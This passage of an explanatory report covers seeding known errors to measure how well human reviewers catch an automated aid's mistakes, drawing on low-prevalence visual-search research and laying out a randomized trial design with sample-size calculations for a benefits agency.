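In the study of newly trained screeners, detection improved during a set of images with many threats. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement lasted into the next set, where threats were rare again. In an earlier series of experiments, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, such as making people respond more slowly or search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

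Spreading the test cases out can also work, if they resemble the real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people look for a rare letter T among Ls. People missed fewer Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known targets. When people had to look for both T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that people paid more attention to shapes like the letter they had been seeing, rather than searching for longer.

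Seeding cases with only one kind of error may do little to help reviewers catch other kinds, and could even make those harder to catch. In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more targets of whichever type was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same. A benefits office that seeds only arithmetic mistakes might teach its officers to check the sums and overlook a missing document.

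The number of errors an office can practically seed may also be too small to change how officers work. If the aid is wrong in 1% of cases and the office adds seeded errors to another 2%, officers see errors about three times as often, but 97% of recommendations are still right. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to affect how radiologists read. Seeding half of all files would be more noticeable, but would double the workload.

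Changing the instructions might be cheaper. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three small experiments in which people were asked to point out the item most similar to the target in every image, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. The equivalent for a reviewer might be to name the most doubtful point in every recommendation, though the experiments did not test that.

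### Are seeded errors too easy to find?

Reviewers may recognise a seeded error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, usually because the object seemed to pass through another one, lay at an odd angle or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it projected the threat into a bag.

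Regular reviewers also get to know the test cases. At the airport Buser studied, the share of projected threats that screeners found rose over the four years, probably because they kept seeing the same images. She suggests replacing about 10% of the images every year. Ghanem advises keeping test cases secret for a similar reason.

Subtle errors are difficult to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten scientific papers. The reviewers found the first set too easily for it to be a useful test. To make errors that were harder to find, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, for instance, they removed the sentence that explained how the main measure was calculated. A benefits office could likewise remove a payslip from a file instead of changing a number.

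*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that seeding errors measures only how well people detect the kinds of error that someone thought to seed. This limit applies even when the seeded errors are realistic. The best errors to seed are probably the aid's own past mistakes, especially those that random audits turned up. Mistakes that reviewers reported are less suitable, because reviewers were already able to spot them.

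An organisation can use audits to check how well its catch rate for seeded errors reflects its catch rate for the aid's own errors. Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the aid's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently seeded errors that they miss. If the office with the 43% catch rate in its audit caught 65% of seeded errors, it missed 57% of the aid's own errors and 35% of the seeded ones, a ratio of about 1.6. A ratio well above 1 would mean that these reviewers find the aid's own errors harder to spot, so the office should not report the 65% to regulators as its catch rate. It could still use the seeded errors to compare two ways of working, as long as both groups of reviewers get the same ones.

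### A trial that an employer could run

Suppose a large benefits agency wants to know whether five extra minutes per file help its officers catch more errors. It could randomly assign officers to the usual time or the extra time, and place the same test files in both groups' work over several months. It should spread the test files thinly so that errors stay about as rare as usual.

If officers now catch 50% of seeded errors and the agency wants to detect a rise to 65%, it can estimate the number of errors each group needs to see:

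n ≈ 7.85 × [0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

A slightly more exact formula gives about 170. The 7.85 comes from the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the trial would detect a real improvement of this size four times out of five.

This assumes every result is independent, as if 170 officers in each group saw one seeded error each. But an officer who catches one error is more likely to catch the next, so ten results from one person give less information than ten results from ten people. The agency allows for this by multiplying 170 by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of seeded errors per officer and r is the correlation between one officer's results. The table uses an assumed r of 0.1.

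| Seeded errors per officer | Seeded errors per group | Officers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |
| 40 | 833 | 21 |

With this correlation, the agency needs at least 17 officers in each group, no matter how many errors it gives them. A team of five would have to run the trial jointly with other offices. If officers who sit together are likely to share what they learn, the agency should assign whole offices to groups at random, which requires even more people.

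A trial of this size may still miss a harmful rise in false alarms. Detecting an increase from 10% to 15% takes nearly 700 correct test recommendations per group, even if all the results are independent. The agency should therefore also audit the overrides both groups make in their real work.

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of seeded errors that the officer marks as wrong |
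| False alarm rate | Share of correct test recommendations that she marks as wrong |
| Errors corrected | Share of seeded errors for which the final decision is right |
| Minutes spent | Working time on each file, including real ones |
| Errors that get through in real work | Blind audit of a random sample from both groups |

To distinguish officers who miss an error from those who notice it but don't act, the organisation could use the form to ask whether they think the recommendation is wrong before asking for their decision. Both groups should get this question, since it may make people think harder. If overrides normally need a supervisor's approval, test files should go through that step too, because it may deter officers from overriding.

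The minutes spent on each file show whether officers used the extra time and how much of it each additional catch took. Lijo recommends dividing the difference in time by the difference in errors that get through. Suppose officers spend three more minutes per file, the aid is wrong in 5% of cases and the catch rate rises from 50% to 65%. The extra time then prevents 0.75 errors per 100 files and takes 300 minutes, or 400 minutes per error prevented. If false alarms don't change, the extra time is worthwhile when the harm from a missed error, including harm to the claimant, outweighs the value of 400 minutes of an officer's time.

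The agency could test training or structured reflection in the same way. Officers who fill in a reflection form will also spend longer on each file, so to learn whether the form itself helps, the agency needs a comparison group that gets the same extra time without it. For training, the seeded errors should include kinds that the course did not cover, or the trial will only show that officers remember the examples.

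The agency should repeat the measurement perhaps six months later, with test files that nobody has seen. It can divide the test files at random into two sets before the trial starts, so that both are about equally difficult. The comparison group should not receive the training or extra time until the second measurement is finished. Catch rates may rise in both groups as officers get used to being tested, and without a comparison group the agency could mistake that rise for a lasting effect of the training.
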